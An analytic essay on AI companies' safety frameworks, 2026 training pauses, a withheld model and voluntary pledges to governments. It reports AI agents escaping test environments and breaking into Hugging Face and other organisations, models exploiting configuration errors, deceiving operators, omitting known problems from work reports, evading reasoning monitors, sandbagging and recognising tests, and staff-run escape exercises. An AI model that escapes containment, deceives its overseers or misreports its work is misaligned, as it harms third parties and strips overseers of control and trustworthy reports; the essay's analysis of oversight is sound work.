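Even a powerful safety team has authority over only one company. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, gave this as a reason for his alarm. He said a laboratory that wanted to be responsible would still face others willing to cut corners to catch up, and that this pushes all of them to speed up (Fortune, 2025).

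Safety teams can weaken that pressure by publishing methods that let every company lose less by being cautious, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This is probably the most useful way for a safety team to address the collective action problem, so a company that gives its safety researchers too little computing power does harm beyond its own products.

Staff also take their knowledge with them when they move. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic, so Anthropic gained the expertise that OpenAI lost. If enough good researchers avoid careless employers, companies have more reason to be careful. But these moves could also leave nobody inclined to object at the most careless company, which may need such people most.

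The dispute over readable reasoning shows the limits of this influence. A safety team can work out how to read a model's reasoning and persuade its own managers to keep it readable, but it can't make rivals do the same. If a design that hides a model's reasoning turns out to be faster or more capable, a company that refuses to use it falls behind those that adopt it. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and OpenAI's research leaders agreed that this requires a commitment from the whole industry.

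## Safety frameworks, pauses and withheld releases

A safety framework lets a company decide which test results would require it to act, and how, before a dangerous model exists and a launch date depends on the decision. Without one, a safety researcher who wants to delay a model usually has to argue for the delay close to launch, when a competitor may be about to release something better.

Until 2026, outsiders could judge these documents mostly by their wording. Then a model reached the top danger level in OpenAI's framework for the first time, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work after accidents. Outsiders can now compare the documents with some of what the companies have done.

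### How a framework is supposed to work

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework spells out every step of the process. The April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI applied it to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI starts by choosing which capabilities to track. Each must be measurable and plausibly able to cause severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people couldn't cause without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to undo. Three capabilities met these conditions: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet them, and moved political manipulation from the framework to its ordinary usage rules.

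The next step is to set a threshold based on what a model can do, because a company that waited for actual harm would act too late. In cybersecurity, a model is at the "High" level if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

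Testers then try to find the most the model can do. They use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, since a determined attacker would do the same. Automated tests come first, and a score above a set level suggests that the model may have crossed the threshold. The internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether it has, and doesn't have to follow the score. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the model. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

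A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards against malicious users and against harm the model causes on its own. OpenAI must have these safeguards ready before it releases a model at the "High" level, and during development for a model at the "Critical" level.

Nearly every step depends on somebody's judgement. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. Filters that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse a model may be enough if an attacker needs dozens of successes, but they would be close to useless if he needs only one and can keep trying. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than the one before, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance they must provide.

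### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In such a case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the level, so the company could not wait until it was certain.

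OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation was running under the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

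On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so testers assembled a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests run by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

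In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

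Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written down a Critical standard. On a looser reading, the new controls were that standard, and any work that met them could continue. *Path to Astra* says that safeguards at this level must prevent attackers from using the model, and quickly detect and contain a model that exceeds its authority. It states these as aims and sets no test score or failure rate that the safeguards have to meet. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was in progress, but OpenAI was still using the old text when it confirmed the rating two weeks later.

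OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It announced the rating, delayed its largest training run and withheld the model's most marketable hacking skills, which a company that ignored its framework would not have done. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, decided that it had met it, and restarted, all within about three weeks.

The evidence for the safeguards is encouraging, though it comes from OpenAI itself. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. The attempts that succeeded would still have had to get past separate filters. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the security systems around the test. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

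A perfect record in a trap is weaker evidence of obedience if the model recognises traps. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* considers GPT-6 Astra already highly aware of when it is being tested, and quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's successor showed more signs of this awareness. The 56-point difference could mean either that Astra is more obedient or that it has learned what a test looks like.

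### Clauses about careless rivals

A framework that binds only one company, like any unilateral restraint, leaves its rivals free to carry on. The companies know this, and some have stated in their frameworks how they may respond.

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

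The last condition limits the damage more than it may appear to. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 100, OpenAI is at 80, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model at 50. The condition lets OpenAI drop to 51. If the rival has the same clause, it can't use OpenAI's move as an excuse to go lower, because OpenAI is still above it. But a rival with no such clause can fall to 30, and OpenAI is then allowed to drop to 31. So the least careful company sets the minimum for everyone who reserves this right, even if all the others would have preferred to stay at 80.

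OpenAI's public announcement would at least warn people that this was happening. The framework also tells the Safety Advisory Group to consider four things when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and one of them is the risk that already exists because of other companies' models. An adviser could conclude that a release adds little danger because a similar model is already available. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this reasoning in an ordinary release decision. *Path to Astra* does not say that Astra's release depended on either provision.

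Anthropic changed its position more openly. It had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but it dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that, to avoid slowing its development, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on plans for future safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on reports that assess the risks.

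The reasoning behind the change is reasonable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause makes people safer only if the company that pauses is in the lead. A promise to pause only when ahead fits that model fairly well. It also avoids leaving the least cautious developer to decide how the technology arrives after the most cautious one stops.

There are good replies to this argument. A company can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it can't be sure whether it is in the lead, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't. If all the leading companies adopted the same condition and the race were close, each could truthfully say that it had no significant lead, and none would pause. The argument also assumes that the danger comes from the frontier as a whole. If a company's agents might break out of its own test environment, as some did that summer, its pause removes that danger whatever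 its rivals do. That case is closer to Gan's model, in which each developer contributes a share of the risk.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) objected more generally that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards across the industry can weaken over time. Each step down looks small compared with what others are doing, and no company has to defend the total decline. They also wanted companies to publish a list of changes with reasons for each, because outsiders otherwise struggle to tell a sensible correction from a weakening of standards.

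Anthropic's board and trustees must approve any decision based largely on competitors posing a greater danger. This rule is stricter about approval than OpenAI's clause, which has stricter requirements for public disclosure.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers more kinds of danger than the other two. Of the 12 companies' frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, only Google DeepMind's covered all four dangers they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that does AI research. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. But Google DeepMind commits to less when a model becomes dangerous. Stelling and colleagues marked it down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies that have weakened an earlier pledge to pause. The wide list of dangers is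 useful to the company's own testers, but the wording of the response matters more to outsiders who want to know what Google would do after a bad test result.

### What the frameworks are worth on paper

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% if it partly addresses it, 75% if it covers it in substantial detail, and 100% only if its treatment is exemplary. Vague language such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

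One researcher scored each criterion, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four parts that count equally towards the total.

| Part of the framework | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
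| Analysing risks and setting limits | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic came first and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The final column shows the total for a hypothetical framework that matches the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. That total is 54%, 20 points above Anthropic's score and three times the median.

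The 20-point gap weakens the common excuse that a practice is impossible, since a competitor has already promised it. The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides, who checks and who can object. Anthropic was the only company to describe an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A company could copy these arrangements from any large bank without a scientific breakthrough, but they would give someone the power to obstruct management.

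The combined score is weaker evidence of what one company could manage, because each company has probably promised what is easiest for it. Meta may find it easy to publish detailed threat scenarios, and Anthropic may find it easy to appoint a risk officer. A company that made every promise would take on a combination of burdens that no competitor has accepted.

Even the imaginary company would score only just over 50%. No company scored above 10% for looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk is too much. Without a set limit, a company can gradually lower its standards and never be in breach.

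The scores have limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They measure written promises, so they can underrate a careful company with a short document or overrate a careless one with a good writer. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and a different group could weight them differently. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which still included the promise to pause that the company later removed, so the 34% is a poor guide to the policy now in force.

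### What stopped in 2026

Accidents in 2026 tested the companies in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they also broke into four other services. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

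Most of the pauses that followed concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. This stage is risky because the model may try things nobody intended, often with tools such as a web browser. The details below come mainly from OpenAI's announcements and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or held back | What continued, or how it ended |
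|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The pause lasted two weeks; smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls |
| From 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work resumed task by task; OpenAI declared Astra fit for release on 1 September |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | The run restarted; some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
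| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations, and its higher-risk training environments | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Training resumed without live internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
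| Reported in November | Anthropic | One step of pre-training, and some tests with internet access | Neither company announced a general halt |

OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, ending its September pause, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training.

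OpenAI used the time to test its own defences by setting teams of AI agents to escape from its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, finding unknown flaws in software that OpenAI relied on, moving between systems that should have been separate, and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults before restarting. It also reported finding no easy way for an agent to reach the internet without the monitors detecting it.

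Tan's most pessimistic result assumes that waiting does not improve safety, but the 11-day pause produced a list of specific repairs. Some of them, such as the fixes to widely used open-source software, also help other companies. The agents might have found the same faults while training continued, but the models in training would have had access to those faults in the meantime.

The summer pause also exposed a gap in monitoring. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run that used tools. It has since added a stop rule. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like a safety framework, the rule sets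 a condition for stopping, but it applies within minutes. It is probably also easier to follow, because nobody has to interpret the word "sufficiently" during an incident.

By November the company had extended the idea. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees can use a newly trained model, and another before customers can. These reviews partly close a gap in the 2025 framework, which required little during development until a model was Critical. But the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee "may" be involved in these decisions, and it isn't clear who decides when to involve them.

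### The model OpenAI kept back

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a withheld release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. Either fault is manageable in a model that can do little harm, but this model descends from one rated Critical, and the two faults together could leave its operators unaware of an attack until afterwards.

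Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that it was OpenAI's to make. A private company found the fault, judged how serious it was and chose what to do. With a larger competitor close behind, it could have chosen differently, and no one outside the company would have had the power to stop it.

OpenAI also gave up little, since it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. The replacement was not obviously safer than GPT-6 Astra. According to the OpenAI assessment that thezvi quotes, it performed about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known problems when it reported on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusals after finding that they had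 become easier to trick.

The standard that GPT-6.1 failed appears to be roughly "no worse than the last model". It is a real standard, but companies can meet it indefinitely while the abilities that need controlling keep growing. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning it could serve as a capable research engineer for every researcher at the company. The framework's only specific requirement at that level is better security, so it gave OpenAI no reason to hold the model back once that security was in place.

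### What the rivals did

September was a good time to see whether one company's restraint encourages others. OpenAI had stopped its most advanced training, and the head of Anthropic had just published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself.

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear to have acted in response to OpenAI. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's pause began. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before the pause ended. It initially restricted access to the model, possibly as a precaution, but did not delay the announcement. Meta delayed a model in its Muse series, citing safety and security. Mark Zuckerberg described that delay on 15 September, before OpenAI's second pause, and implied in the same remarks that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down.

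The dates are weak evidence of whether the 11-day pause influenced rivals. Companies plan launches months ahead, and a rival could have slowed its training without telling anyone. The pause was also too short to change another company's plans, even if that company's managers admired it.

OpenAI's late disclosure of its pauses made a response even less likely. It announced the two-week summer pause after it had ended. It resumed training on 1 October, but the news reports about this are dated 23 and 24 October. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hold back together only if each one soon notices when the other starts racing again. A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's pause in August would have learned of it too late, and one that paused with OpenAI in September could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

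By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both showing some restraint. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), summarising an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes unreleased models at both companies that are more capable and harder to control than any on sale. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued publicly for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Both companies had become worried after similar accidents, but neither had agreed to stop if the other did, and OpenAI had released two new models the week before.

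### Repairs and sacrifices

Most of the pauses in the table are like an airline grounding its planes after a crash. The airline loses money, but it could lose far more by flying with the same fault, so the grounding isn't evidence that it puts the public ahead of its shareholders. After July, another break-in would have brought OpenAI more investigations and perhaps more lawsuits, and a company that can't control its own agents will struggle to sell them. OpenAI had a selfish reason to stop until it had fixed the problem, and would have had the same reason even without rivals.

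To accept a competitive loss for the common good, a company would have to hold back a product that it could safely sell, or whose risks would fall almost entirely on other people, while a rival was free to take its customers. It would also have to keep holding the product back after finishing its own repairs.

The delay to OpenAI's largest training run comes fairly close. OpenAI said that meeting its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it held that run until it had more evidence about how its models behaved. It was acting on a future danger, though the July accident had made that danger vivid. Withholding Astra's strongest hacking tools from most customers is another candidate. The victims of a cyberattack would mostly have been strangers, and many customers would have paid for those tools. But a large attack carried out with Astra would also have been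 a disaster for OpenAI, so the company and the public shared an interest in withholding them. GPT-6.1 Astra is also an in-between case, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them.

The restraint is useful despite these mixed motives, because people whose networks stayed intact in August benefited whatever the reason. But the motives help predict what a company will do next time. A company that pauses to protect itself will do so when it expects to bear the damage, and most readily just after an accident, while memory and press coverage are fresh. Its promises are least reliable when the harm is slow, is spread thinly across many people, or will be blamed on another company.

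The hardest case in OpenAI's framework, a model that is Critical for self-improvement, has yet to arise. A model reaches this level if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, as with Astra. But OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking skills and still sell the rest of the model. Halting would be harder with a model that speeds up research fivefold, because it would be the most valuable thing a company in a race could own, and competitors could build their own during the pause.

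## Joint pledges to governments and how far they were kept

A company that won't hold back a valuable model alone might do so if its rivals promised to do the same. A joint pledge may help arrange this, because competitors make the same promise in public to a government that can embarrass them later. The pledge can slow a race between them only if it requires the companies to give up something they value and each can see whether the others are keeping it.

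The large American developers have signed three main pledges: commitments to the White House in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, the last in July 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
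| Main duties | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | Assess severe risks, set limits and publish a safety framework | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Models covered | New models more powerful than earlier ones | Models at or beyond the level of the most advanced | Frontier models, in training and in use |
| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first; the companies later accepted dates in December 2026 and January 2027 |
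| Reporting | Public reports on new models | The framework, and public information on how the company applies it | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

### The 2023 commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

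1. Have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking.
2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, so that people can recognise them.
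6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them.
7. Study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public to understand it.

The commitments applied only to future models. At the first signing, in July, they covered models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company well behind the leaders might never have built a covered model. For the second signing, in September, the White House changed the definition to cover models more powerful than the company's own previous best. This brought in a smaller developer's next flagship, but still left out new models weaker than the company's best.

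The signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but they did not agree on a way to check compliance.

### Thirty questions for 16 companies

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked for themselves whether companies had kept their pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment.

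A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them separately judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. If both had awarded points at random at the study's average rate, they would have agreed about half the time. The scoring was therefore reasonably consistent, but many judgements were open to dispute.

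One indicator comes from the seventh commitment, in which companies promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made safety assessments part of the pre-launch process and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users.

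Anthropic failed this indicator even though it has several separate safety teams. OpenAI also failed it, in the year it closed its Superalignment team. The scores don't distinguish between the two failures because Wang and colleagues found no document for either company that met the standard.

### What the companies scored

| Company | Indicators met | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
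| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |

The average for all 16 companies is 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results. An earlier version gave 52%. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion that companies could publicly show they had done about half of what they promised.

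The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. (The results section also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right. The other five companies scored at most two points each, so the average could be no higher than 10 out of 48, or 21%.) This weakness is worrying because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some of the zeros matter less, though, because a few of the signatories hardly develop models of their own.

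Companies also scored badly on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34%. Salesforce, for example, got no point because it cited its existing reward scheme without specifying that it covered its AI systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, but half of them made no sound or image models and passed all four of those indicators automatically. Those four points are worth 13% of the total, as much as Apple's entire score. Every company also got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because all 16 had joined a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute.

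Every company reported what its models could do, which also serves as advertising. Fewer let outsiders test their systems or showed how they protected their model weights, steps that cost money and can be embarrassing. This pattern is consistent with companies mostly keeping the promises that suited them, although secrecy about security would also produce some of the low scores.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. About 3 percentage points of this gap come from the scoring, because companies earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the forum. The members are also among the largest developers of frontier models and have more staff to write the reports that the study counted.

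The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months before the scoring ended, so the first group's two extra months probably explain little of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments.

### What a high or low score can hide

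Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored zero on them by disclosing nothing. Companies sometimes have good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a company watches for disloyal employees would help those employees. But each security indicator was publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have revealed more.

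The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with the child-protection organisations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it, because the commitment offered no way to weigh one against the other.

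A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed what a company did, either. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it pledged to do such testing. It would earn the same points for later tests whether or not the pledge influenced them. To measure the pledge's effect, researchers would need to score the same companies before they signed, or compare them with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues did neither. They recommend that companies making future pledges report what they did differently as a result.

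The study's evidence is also nearly two years old. Since then, OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff and several companies have rewritten their frameworks, so the scores are a poor guide to how these companies behave now.

### Seoul asks for a document by a date

The companies that signed in Seoul in May 2024 were a more international group. They included Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China, alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. Companies often justify developing AI quickly by pointing to foreign rivals, so a pledge that some of those rivals have signed may be more useful than one that covers only American firms.

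The eight Seoul commitments aim to improve risk management, make responsibility clear inside each company, and make companies open enough for outsiders to follow what they do. Each company agreed to assess its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, during training. It also agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025.

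The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, which went much further than anything in the 2023 pledge. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also keep details from the public if they were commercially sensitive or if releasing them would increase the risk.

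Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by 2025, when Stelling and colleagues scored them. These included all eight large companies covered here, but only four of the other 12 signatories. The number may have risen since, partly because California and the European Union have started to regulate such documents.

The Seoul pledge is better evidence than the 2023 commitments that a joint pledge can change what companies do, although a 60% success rate is unimpressive for a promise to publish a document. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the summit, so the pledge doesn't explain those. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, so the pledge probably prompted them.

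Companies produced documents in response to the deadline, but most were thin. Stelling and colleagues gave the typical framework less than a fifth of the available marks.

Companies have kept their promises to pause less well than their promises to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Anthropic's current policy lets it carry on if it has no significant lead, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. Anthropic could reply that companies were always free to revise their thresholds as they learned more. The companies and governments in Seoul didn't appoint anyone to judge whether such a change breaches the pledge.

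Some of the four cited their competitors, although most of those competitors had made the same promise. A joint pledge should relieve that worry, but in Seoul each company promised to stop at a limit it set itself, based on its own interpretation of its own tests. No company had a reliable way of knowing whether a rival was near its limit or had passed it without saying so.

### The four layers of the 2026 accord

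The Trump AI accord came after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly proposed it at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. A company that writes its own obligations will probably choose ones it finds acceptable.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord.

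- **Internal controls.** The company's monitoring should notice the attempt, and its other controls should stop the agent from getting in. The accord asks for monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- **An internal checking team.** These employees find out whether the monitoring works, perhaps by staging a fake escape to see if the alarm goes off. If it doesn't, they make sure that somebody repairs it.
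- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An outside organisation carries out its own assessment of the controls, without relying on the internal team's word.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditor, and have to ensure that the company fixes what they found.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, whereas the 2023 commitments focused on making products safe before public release. This is an improvement because the July attack on Hugging Face began during testing.

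The accord requires more change from some companies than from others. OpenAI already has a safety committee on its board and agreements with four outside evaluators, so it may need to add little. xAI has no known oversight body or meaningful safety team, so it has much more to do. If xAI builds all four layers, the accord will have achieved something that public criticism had not. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier pledges but not the accord, so it does not apply to them.

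### What the accord leaves open

The companies face no penalty for breaking the accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord also doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company could therefore pick an auditor it expects to be lenient, and the two could agree on an easy test. The next section covers who the auditors are and whether the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, could punish a company for breaking its pledge.

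The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company intends to monitor only a tenth of its training runs and does so flawlessly, an auditor could truthfully report that its controls are operating as intended. OpenAI's monitoring before July 2026 had a milder version of this problem, because it concentrated on the runs that the company thought were riskiest.

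None of the four layers includes a duty to publish. The auditor reports to the board committee, so if the directors receive bad news and do little about it, the public and rival companies may never find out. This limits how much the audits can build trust between competitors.

The accord also sets no danger level at which a company must stop, which is a step back from Seoul. Nor does it limit how fast companies may develop AI, and Gan concluded from his model that it would therefore not slow the race. Axios reporter Basu summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

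President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards, Hindustan Times reported. His description seems closer to the text, in which the companies agree to keep meeting to develop standards and best practices.

### From signatures to deadlines

Nobody in the federal government had the job of publicly following up on the 2023 commitments. The accord has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days after the signing. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

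The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use research, and control over AI models.

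Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael of the defence department, another task force leader, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

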